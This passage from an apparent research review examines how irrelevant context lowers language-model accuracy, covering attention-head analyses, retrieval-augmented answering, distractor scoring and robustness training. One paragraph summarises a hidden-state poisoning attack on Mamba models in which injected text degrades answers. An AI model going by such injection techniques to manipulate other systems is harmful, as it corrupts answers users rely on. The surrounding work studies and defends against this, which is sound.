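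Newer models show a different trend for whole sentences. In a survey of opinions, Liu and Chu found that the increase in log-probability per token for a repeated sentence fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one with 32 billion parameters. The increase for sentences not in the prompt grew with model size, from about 0.4–0.6 to 0.8–1.0 across four model families. The measures are not equivalent, because the score for a whole sentence includes words the model predicts after seeing the start of the repetition. Larger models may repeat exact wording less while responding more to the topic or style of the context.

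### Why "Berlin" loses support

Entrainment explains why "useful" gains probability, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause by checking several places in five models where the calculation might go wrong.

They first checked what the model recalls about Germany. MLPs at the position of a country's name add information associated with that country. An irrelevant sentence barely changed the measured amount of this information, so the model had not lost its knowledge of the subject. MLPs at the position of "Computers" also added words associated with computers.

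Some heads then copied this irrelevant material to the final position. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the information at one earlier position with that of another word while keeping every attention weight fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. Some of the copying continued when the prompt contained no repeated cue. But copying did not explain the fall in the correct answer's logit, because preventing eight such heads from attending to the irrelevant sentence changed that logit by only −0.01 to +0.11.

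Heads in the middle layers that look for text matching the question mostly avoided irrelevant material. They gave unrelated filler about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a correct answer stated in a matching sentence. The researchers therefore searched all heads for those that gave the correct answer less support when they attended to irrelevant text. For each head h, they calculated an intrusion score:

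$$s(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{h,i}\,\max\left(0,\;d_{h,i}^{\text{clean}}-d_{h,i}^{\text{attacked}}\right)$$

Here $a_{h,i}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to the irrelevant text in prompt i, and d is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the sentence about computers and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, that prompt adds 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, before averaging. A head that copies "Computers" but whose contribution to "Berlin" is unchanged scores zero.

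The researchers called the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads and split their output by source. The table shows how much the total direct contribution of 20 such heads to the correct answer changed when a short irrelevant sentence came first. It omits the start-of-input marker, which had little effect.

| Model | Total change | From the irrelevant sentence | From the subject and relation words | From the final position |
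|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.51 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.49 | −0.37 |

Support for the correct answer fell because the heads obtained less from the query, while the irrelevant sentence contributed almost nothing against the answer. The heads may have obtained less partly because the irrelevant sentence takes attention away from the query. For example, if "Germany" would add 2 to the support for "Berlin" at full attention, it adds 1 when a head gives it half of its attention. If "Computers" reduces that share to 30%, "Germany" adds only 0.6, even if "Computers" itself has no effect on "Berlin".

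In Llama and Mistral, however, the attention heads took nearly all of the extra attention from the marker at the start of the input, so a shift in attention away from the query cannot explain their losses. The loss came from the final position, so earlier layers had probably changed the information stored there.

To test whether intrusion heads lower the correct answer's logit, the researchers replaced the outputs of the 20 highest-scoring heads with those heads' outputs on the same query without the irrelevant sentence. This reversed 24% of the drop in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL, compared with 2–5% for random heads. It recovered nothing in Qwen, where a short irrelevant sentence had raised the correct answer's logit by 0.5. Intrusion heads are therefore one cause of the drop, but not the main one in every model.

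The effect looks less serious than the fall in the logit suggests. In Llama, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 but its lead over the strongest rival by only 0.28, so most of the fall did not bring the model closer to a different answer. Much of the change in the heads' support also disappeared when the comparison prompt contained neutral filler of the same length instead of no context. This part may come from having any text at all before the query.

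The size of the drop depends partly on which sentences are used. *The Intrusion Pathway* normally used the most damaging sentence from a pool for each query, though randomly chosen sentences produced the same general pattern. This selection may help explain why it found that irrelevant sentences lowered the correct answer's logit by 0.53 in Pythia-6.9B, while *Better and Worse with Scale* found a rise of 0.38 in the same model.

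The researchers consider intrusion heads distinct from entrainment heads. In Llama, none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads from *Llama See, Llama Do*. This is weak evidence by itself, since two random sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. Their positions are better evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

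### Masking about ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues then tried to stop intrusion heads from using the context. They selected about ten of these heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, leaving out any that retrieve answers from helpful text. Each time the model predicted a token, a mask prevented the selected heads from attending to the context from the final position.

Masking does more than remove the context's contribution, because softmax redistributes the blocked attention. If P is the part of a head's output that comes from the context, U is the rest and a is the share of attention on the context, then

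$$\text{output before}=P+U,\qquad \text{output after}=\frac{U}{1-a}$$

When a quarter of the attention is on the context, the mask removes P and multiplies the query's contribution by 1.33. This could restore some of the support the query had lost.

The researchers chose the heads on simple factual questions, then used the same heads on four other tasks. GSM-IC and GSM-DC are the maths tests with irrelevant sentences and quantities. HotpotQA had unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs added to its evidence, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, had unrelated abstracts added. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each remedy recovered in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

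| Task | About ten heads masked | Top 20 heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Some of the 20 heads also retrieve useful evidence, which probably explains why masking all 20 recovered less. Choosing the heads separately for each task gave almost the same ten, so these heads seem to have a similar role in different tasks.

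Results varied widely around the 57% average. With eight extra paragraphs in HotpotQA, masking raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points. Mistral scored 72% on clean input, 24% with the paragraphs added, and 58% after masking. With four extra paragraphs, masking changed the four models' accuracy by between −4 and +4 points. With one abstract added in PubMedQA, masking lowered Pythia's accuracy from 66% to 57%. On the PubMedQA conditions with results for all three remedies, the ten-head mask recovered 45.3% instead of 63.3%. Using that figure would lower the overall average to about 52%.

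It is also unclear why the mask works. On factual questions in Llama, masking the ten heads raised the correct answer's logit by only about 0.01, although irrelevant text had lowered it by 1.45 to 1.88. Yet the same mask recovered 12 points of Llama's accuracy on GSM-IC. The heads may matter more when a model has to work through several steps or a long context, but the analysis of single-word answers does not show this.

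### Why the mask needs to know what is context

The mask blocks attention to positions that someone has marked as context, whether or not the text there is relevant. In the prompt about Germany, the boundary is obvious because the first sentence is context and the second is the query. But in a maths problem, the irrelevant sentence may be between two necessary facts. In a chat, the question, the evidence and the unrelated material may all be in the same message.

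Developers could mark all supporting documents as context, mask the intrusion heads there, and rely on other heads to find the evidence. When the context was entirely helpful, masking 20 intrusion heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at most 0.024 nats, compared with 0.075–0.189 nats for masking retrieval heads. But when the context contained both a helpful and an irrelevant passage, masking all of it lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Masking only the irrelevant passage avoids blocking the evidence, but a developer who knows which passage is irrelevant can delete it instead.

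The method also requires access to the network's internal calculations, so users of closed models cannot apply it. Kukreja and colleagues developed it on base models with at most about 8 billion parameters. When they applied the same analysis to an instruction-tuned version of Llama, masking ten heads changed the correct answer's logit by +0.006 after a short irrelevant sentence and by −0.017 after a long passage.

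### Replacing the final state with a clean one

Clean-state patching, a diagnostic test, has the highest recovery of the remedies. The researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save the final position's vector from a layer near the end of the network. They then run the model on the prompt with the irrelevant text, substitute the saved vector at the same point, and run the remaining layers. They repeat this for every token of the answer.

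Patching recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. On GSM-IC it recovered 108.8%, so the patched models did slightly better than they had on clean input. But patching requires the clean prompt, and anyone who has that prompt can just run the model on it.

In Llama, the researchers replaced the vector before the last two of 32 layers, when most of the calculation was complete. The high figure therefore shows that irrelevant text still present at other positions does little further damage in those two layers, but not where the earlier damage occurred.

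### Models with a fixed-size memory

In a transformer, "Computers" can draw attention away from "Germany", but later tokens can still attend to the vectors for "Germany". Mamba instead compresses everything it has processed into a fixed-size memory that it updates with each new token. New text can therefore overwrite earlier information, and the model has no separate record of it.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested this with true-or-false questions about research abstracts earlier in the prompt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, short injected text lowered Mamba-2.8b's score by an average of 62%, from 0.242 to about 0.09. Its accuracy fell from 62% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. The scores of SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

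The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because only SmolLM3-3B was trained to follow instructions and Mamba-2.8b was already much worse at the task on clean input. The injected text was also adversarial, so the 62% drop is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary irrelevant text. Still, the result suggests that the gates that helped Mamba discount corrupted examples can also discard information the model will need later.

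## Irrelevant passages in retrieval-augmented answering

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added the irrelevant text on purpose. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds it in everyday use. A search program, the retriever, looks through a collection such as Wikipedia for passages that might help with a question. A language model, the generator, then answers with those passages in its prompt. The passages give the model access to facts too recent or obscure for it to have learned in training.

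A common kind of retriever uses two networks, $E_Q$ and $E_D$, to turn the question q and every passage d into vectors. It scores each passage by the dot product

$$s(q,d)=E_Q(q)\cdot E_D(d)$$

and passes the few with the highest scores to the generator. A high score means that a passage resembles the question, but the passage may still lack the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, found that one such retriever's first result contained the right answer for only 25% of questions. For 39% of questions, none of the first ten results did.

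Passages that do not help are of three kinds. Suppose the question is what colour Napoleon's horse was:

- A random passage has nothing to do with the question, such as a list of Android versions.
- A related passage is on the topic but lacks the answer, such as one that gives the colour of Joséphine's horse.
- A false passage gives a wrong answer, such as the wrong colour for Napoleon's horse.

Passages that are related to the question but don't help answer it are called hard negatives, and passages that contain false information are called conflicting context. Retrievers select passages that resemble the question, so most of the useless passages they return are hard negatives. Tests that use only random passages are therefore a poor guide to how models perform in ordinary RAG.

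### When search made answers worse

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on five question sets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, while 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle questions require combining several facts. StrategyQA questions require unstated steps ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?"), and Fermi questions ask for rough estimates. The model received no passage, the top Google result from Wikipedia, or a random passage (the top result for a different question). For questions with several steps, it received a new passage at each step. The filter in the table is a remedy described below.

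| Question set | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 29.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 39.9 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 55.9 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 22.1 | 27.7 |

Search greatly improved scores on the first three sets, where a passage can state a needed fact. It lowered the score on StrategyQA and made almost no difference on Fermi. These scores come from prompts whose worked examples contained no passages. When each worked example included a top search result, random passages lowered scores much more, to 17.2 on Natural Questions. The model had apparently learned from the examples to rely on whatever passage it received.

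Yoran and colleagues also examined questions that the model answered correctly only without a passage. On Natural Questions, the passage contained the model's wrong answer in 77% of cases when it was a low-ranked search result, but in only 37% when it was random. Random passages must therefore cause many errors in some way other than the model copying from them. On 2WikiMQA, random passages sometimes caused the model to loop, and it reached no answer within five steps for 37% of the questions.

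### A filter that checks for support

The filter is a separate network with 407 million parameters, trained to judge whether one text entails another. The main model answers twice, once with the passage and once without. The system keeps the answer made with the passage only if the filter gives at least a 50% probability that the passage entails it. For questions with several steps, each intermediate answer must also pass this test.

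With the filter, random passages did no harm on any of the five sets, but the filter also discarded many useful passages. On 2WikiMQA, the top search result raised the score by 24.0 points without the filter but by only 7.9 points with it. To find out why, the researchers read cases in which the filter gave a low score to a passage that had helped the model. In about half, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the answer was right but did not follow from the passage alone, partly because the model had combined the passage with facts learned in training.

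### Fine-tuning on a mixture

Training can avoid this drawback. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and about 1,500 examples each from 2WikiMQA (500 questions) and StrategyQA (414 questions). Each example contained the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. For comparison, they also trained versions without passages and versions with only top results.

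| Question set and test passage | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

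With random passages, the model trained on the mixture scored within 0.6 points of a model trained and tested without passages. The 0.6-point difference on Natural Questions is no larger than the variation between training runs. The model trained on the mixture also used good passages about as well as the model trained only on top results.

The benefit of training carried over only partly to new kinds of question. After training on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA, the model scored 43.6 on Bamboogle with random passages, compared with 39.5 for the untrained model. With the top search result, it scored 64.7, below the untrained model's 68.0. The comparison somewhat favors the untrained model, which had four worked examples in its prompt while the trained model had one.

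### The dispute over random documents

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents could improve answers. They gave four models Natural Questions queries, each with its gold passage (the one known to contain the answer), and then added other passages before the gold one. With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one related passage lowered this to 42.8%, while adding fourteen random ones raised it to 58.6%. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, but Falcon's fell. Llama 2 also did much worse with random passages when the gold passage came first, far from the question.

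They also added random passages to ordinary search results. This raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, which is the source of the paper's headline relative gain of up to 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped. They suggested retrieving three to five documents and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones. Their tentative explanation was that random text spreads attention out, which might prevent entropy collapse, a state in which attention concentrates on so few tokens that the output degenerates.

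The low starting scores are a reason to doubt the result, because the prompt contained the answer and little else. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *The Powerless Noise* and then changed the set-up one part at a time. The original instruction was to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no document had the answer. The system cut off every output after 15 tokens, and the prompt did not use the chat format the models had been trained on.

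Llama 3 scored only 14.6% in this set-up when given the gold passage alone. Most of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Llama 2 often refused to answer even though the passage contained the answer, and in the chat format it ran out of tokens while introducing its answer. Some of these failures became rarer as random documents were added, so question answering appeared to improve. The table compares the original set-up with one that uses the chat format, allows 100 tokens, and drops both the request for brevity and the "NO-RES" option.

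| Model | Original, gold passage only | Original, 14 random added | Revised, gold passage only | Revised, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

In the revised set-up, the random documents lowered every model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The one exception was that they raised Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4% when a different instruction let the model say it was unsure. The original benefit was therefore mostly an artefact of the instructions and the token limit. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024), which sorts seven types of noise into beneficial and harmful ones, attributes the benefits partly to more standardised answers, which would fit this explanation.

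The new results still support the weaker claim that random passages do little harm. *AttnComp* (2025) offers a possible reason. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the prompt's first token was about the same whether the passages were the top 20 search results or those ranked 81 to 100, but it rose sharply when all the passages were random. The model may therefore be able to direct attention away from text that is plainly off topic. However, *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) found no clear relation between a passage's similarity to the question and the harm it did. For Mistral on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, adding documents at every level of similarity lowered the score, in one case from 50.7 to 43.0.

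### Scoring how distracting a passage is

A related passage may be harmless or very misleading. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the two categories, random and related, with a score. They show a model the question q and one useless passage p, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The score is the probability that it fails to do so:

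$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage mentions the popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distraction score was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. When Falcon-3-3B received this passage after the gold passage, it named the wrong film.

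The researchers then combined the gold passage with a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). Across seven models, hard distractors lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 11.5 points and weak ones by 0.5 to 5.4. Even Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2% with hard distractors. Different models ranked passages similarly, whereas the invented words in Zhang and colleagues' tests affected different questions in different models.

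One weakness of the score is that a model may fail to abstain because it remembers the answer, not because the passage misled it. Amiraz and colleagues deal with this by comparing only passages for the same question, but they apply the same cut-offs, 0.2 and 0.8, to all questions. Some of their hardest distractors also mention a wrong answer, if only to deny it or call it uncertain, so these distractors are close to false passages.

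Better search can make irrelevant passages more distracting. Those near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down, and re-ranking the results with a second network raised the distraction scores of those at the top. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), more than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the first ten results. Models use some positions in a prompt more than others, but arranging passages to exploit this worked no better than shuffling them, because a favourable position increases the influence of distractors as well as evidence. Inserting the passages into the model's own reasoning may work better. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this raised answer scores when the passages were random, and raised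 them more when the passages were false.

Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on their distractors, using 800 questions with five passages each. For half the questions, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting. For the other half, all five were distracting. On Natural Questions, the model scored 32.0% when no passage was relevant, compared with 19.9% after training on ordinary re-ranked results. When one passage was relevant, it scored 59.8%, compared with 63.2%. On PopQA, which covers less famous subjects, the score with relevant passages fell by 3.9 points, slightly more than the score without them rose. Training on hard distractors thus made the model more robust to irrelevant passages but somewhat worse at using relevant ones. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost less and on some sets improved in both respects.

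### RAAT: training on the worst of several noises

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, let the model's own errors decide which noise it trains on. They call the method RAAT. For each question, it goes through these steps:

1. Build four inputs: the gold passage alone, and the gold passage with a random, a related or a false passage. The random passage comes from another question's search results. The false one is a copy of a passage with the answer, in which a wrong name replaces the right one.
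2. Calculate the model's loss on the correct answer for all four inputs. Let $L_{\max}$ be the largest loss and $L_{\min}$ the smallest.
3. Combine them into an adversarial loss, which concentrates on the worst input and adds a penalty for uneven performance:

$$L_{\text{ada}}=L_{\max}+0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

4. As an auxiliary task, have an added layer classify which of the four kinds of input it has received, and calculate its loss, $L_{\text{cls}}$.
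5. Update the weights to reduce $2L_{\text{ada}}+L_{\text{cls}}$.

If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, the adversarial loss is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.949. The input with the highest loss can change as the model learns. In practice, RAAT mostly chose related and false passages. The attack is mild because it picks from three ready-made passages and does not search for new ones.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

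| Training | Gold only | With random | With related | With false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Gold passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four inputs for every question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

RAAT reduced the largest gap from 13.4 points to 2.1 and also had the best score with the gold passage alone. The penalty for uneven performance could have lowered that score, because it also shrinks if the model gets worse at its easiest input. Most of the improvement over the mixture came from training on all four inputs. Choosing the worst of the four and adding the auxiliary task contributed another 2.5 points on average. Removing the auxiliary task lowered the average by only 0.5 points, which could be chance, while removing the penalty lowered accuracy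 with random passages by 2.9 points.

The same name-swapping method produced the false passages in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to recognise swapped names. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, tested RAAT on ordinary search results, with five passages per question and four question sets. On Llama-3-8B, RAAT averaged 44.3%, while simply training on the top search result gave 49.2%. Even on Llama-2-7B, RAAT scored lower, at 40.6% against 41.7%.

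Ding and colleagues conclude that elaborate training matters less as models improve. The better evidence for this comes from IRM, another method, which penalises differences in performance between sets of passages. It beat training on the top result by 5.1 points on Llama 2 but trailed it by 2.3 on Llama 3. Ding and colleagues did not compare clean and noisy versions of the same questions, so their scores combine robustness with skill at using passages. Llama 3 reached 45.9% even after training on passages from other questions, so much of the gain from any of these methods may come from practice at the task. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) argues instead that standard fine-tuning is structurally unsuited to separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, and adds a nonlinear function to how training changes attention.

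### Rewarding models for finding evidence

Several newer methods reward the model for identifying the right passages as well as for its answer. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, used reinforcement learning on questions that need facts from two or more passages. Leaving aside a small term for formatting, the reward is

$$R=5\times[\text{answer correct}]+5\times\frac{\text{needed passages cited}}{\text{passages needed}}-2\times\text{wrong passages cited}$$

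A correct answer that cites one of two needed passages and one useless passage scores 5.5, with 5 points for the answer, 2.5 for the needed passage, and a 2-point deduction for the useless one. Without the deduction, the model could get full marks by citing every passage.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 5,000 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives the F1 score of its answers when the prompt contained up to 18 distractor passages and when it contained only the needed passages.

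| Question set | Untrained, distractors | Untrained, evidence only | Trained, distractors | Trained, evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.7 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| MuSiQue | 25.9 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 65.1 |
| 2Wiki | 48.7 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 75.1 |

Every score rose after the training, so the model lost none of its ability to use good passages. But the gap narrowed only on 2Wiki, from 21.6 points to 4.3. It stayed the same on HotpotQA and widened slightly on MuSiQue, so on those sets the model improved at the task but was no less distractible.

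These figures come from a schedule in which the first half of the training questions had at most one distractor each and the second half had all of them. Including every distractor from the start gave only 40.9 on MuSiQue with distractors. Huang and colleagues suggest that easy examples teach the model to cite, which it must learn before harder examples help much. In GSM-DC, where the maths models had no such separate skill to learn, problems with many distractors made the best training data.

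When no passage contains the answer, a model can say that the evidence is insufficient or answer from memory. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the model for saying that the evidence is insufficient. It removes the evidence from half of the training prompts and replaces it with distractors from several retrievers, so that the model can't recognise these prompts by their obviously irrelevant text. The model must either quote its evidence or declare it insufficient. It receives 0.5 for a valid format and another 1 for deciding correctly whether the evidence is sufficient. When the evidence is present, it receives more for the quotation and the answer. An answer from memory receives nothing extra, whereas Amiraz and colleagues' training rewards it. With 2,000 annotated examples, a model with 4 billion parameters achieved higher overall accuracy than much larger ones.

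Other developers train agents that run their own searches. *SEEDS* (2026) adds a bonus for opening useful documents, and *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which introduced NoisyBench, also rewards a model for finding evidence. In *RAGShaper* (2026), training without distractors lowered an agent's average accuracy from 48.8% to 33.8%. That comparison also removed a stage that injected noise while the agent's training examples were written, so the drop reflects both changes.

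*TRIO* (2026) uses separate agents to expand the query, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and write the answer. When passages ranked 998 to 1,000 replaced three of the five search results, it still answered 40.0% of Bamboogle questions correctly, compared with 19.2% for an older method that alternates search with reasoning. Search-R1, a model trained to reason while searching, was more sensitive to the noise. Some of the replaced passages may have contained the answer, so the test may measure the effect of missing evidence as well as distraction.

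## Unrelated chats, documents and instructions given to assistants and robots

A chatbot's prompt normally contains the whole conversation so far. When a user switches tasks mid-conversation, the earlier messages become irrelevant context without anyone inserting them. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) tested four models on such switches. They began each conversation with six correctly answered examples of one task, then asked a question from another. The table gives the change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, as a percentage of the accuracy with no earlier conversation.

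| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10 ± 11 | −8 ± 5 | −19 ± 1 | −23 ± 7 |
| Judging film reviews | +2 ± 4 | −9 ± 3 | −13 ± 5 | +12 ± 6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14 ± 12 | −8 ± 3 | −12 ± 4 | −8 ± 6 |

Most changes are losses, but some error ranges are wide, and Mistral did better after judging film reviews. The size of the loss also depends on the new task. When the models judged film reviews after one of the other tasks, only one of the twelve changes exceeded 3%.

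Gupta and colleagues also propose a measure of sensitivity that does not require the correct answers, so developers could apply it to real conversations:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(r^*\mid u)}{P(r^*\mid u,h)}\right]$$

Here u is the new question, h is the earlier conversation, and r* is the response the model gives to u alone. A positive τ means the conversation made r* less likely. When Llama answered algebra questions after film reviews, τ was 9.9, so the original response typically became about 20,000 times less likely.

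A high τ does not always mean lower accuracy. When the earlier examples were also algebra questions, Llama's τ was 31.5, but its accuracy changed by only −1 ± 15%. Since r* is the whole response, τ would rise if the examples led the model to reply with a single letter instead of a paragraph, even if it chose the same option.

### How long the conversation has to be

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) measured how a conversation's length affects accuracy. The researchers put real chatbot conversations on other subjects before 198 GPQA science questions and ran each test three times. The table shows accuracy in percent.

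| Model | No conversation | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 54.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.3 | 46.1 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 41.2 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
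| Average | 46.2 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.5 |

About three quarters of the average loss in accuracy occurred within the first 4,000 tokens, and accuracy levelled off after 16,000. Hankache and colleagues suggest that even a short conversation can change answers the model was unsure of, while its confident answers stay the same after a long one. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same company.

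The paper's largest reported drop, 73%, occurred mostly because models stopped using the required answer format, so the scoring program could not read some correct answers. In that test, the earlier conversation consisted of quiz questions on subjects such as law and history, and the formatting instructions appeared only at the very beginning. After 64,000 tokens, Gemini Flash's accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 12.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Repeating the instructions just before the question raised the model's accuracy to 43.8%.

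### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

*Reasoning Shift* tests five models that, unlike those above, write out long reasoning before answering. It presents each problem in three ways: alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays labelled as old data, and as the second of two unrelated problems in a conversation. The table shows the results on GPQA.

| Model | Accuracy alone | After plays | After another problem | Reasoning tokens alone | After plays | After another problem |
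|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 12,364 | 6,939 | 4,722 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 3,638 | 2,047 | 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 57.6 | 72.5 | 10,762 | 3,711 | 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.7 | 12,927 | 10,922 | 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 78.0 | 73.2 | 11,121 | 7,619 | 4,669 |

The paper's headline figure of 74% less reasoning comes from giving Gemini 3 Flash another problem first, which lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points. When given the plays first, gpt-oss-120b wrote 66% less and its accuracy fell by 20.7 points. On a set of olympiad maths problems, the plays lowered the five models' accuracy by between 2.5 and 9.8 points. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs made almost no difference in the two models the researchers tested this way, so the loss did not depend on the text being off topic.

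When text was added, the models mostly cut the checking that follows a first answer. On competition maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without added text and 698 tokens with it. It then continued for 2,624 tokens without the added text and 1,677 with it.

To test whether the context caused this change, the researchers deleted the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on each problem and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop. The model also gave the top confidence rating to 62% of one set of its unfinished solutions without added text, and to 90% of the same set with 16,000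 tokens.

Less checking explains only part of the lost accuracy. The researchers took olympiad solutions that Gemma had written with the plays in its prompt and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% for problems given alone. The plays therefore made the checks less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them, while its accuracy on problems given alone was 74.5%.

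Asking for maximum effort did not restore the length of the reasoning. It raised accuracy after the plays by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.9 for Gemma, but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

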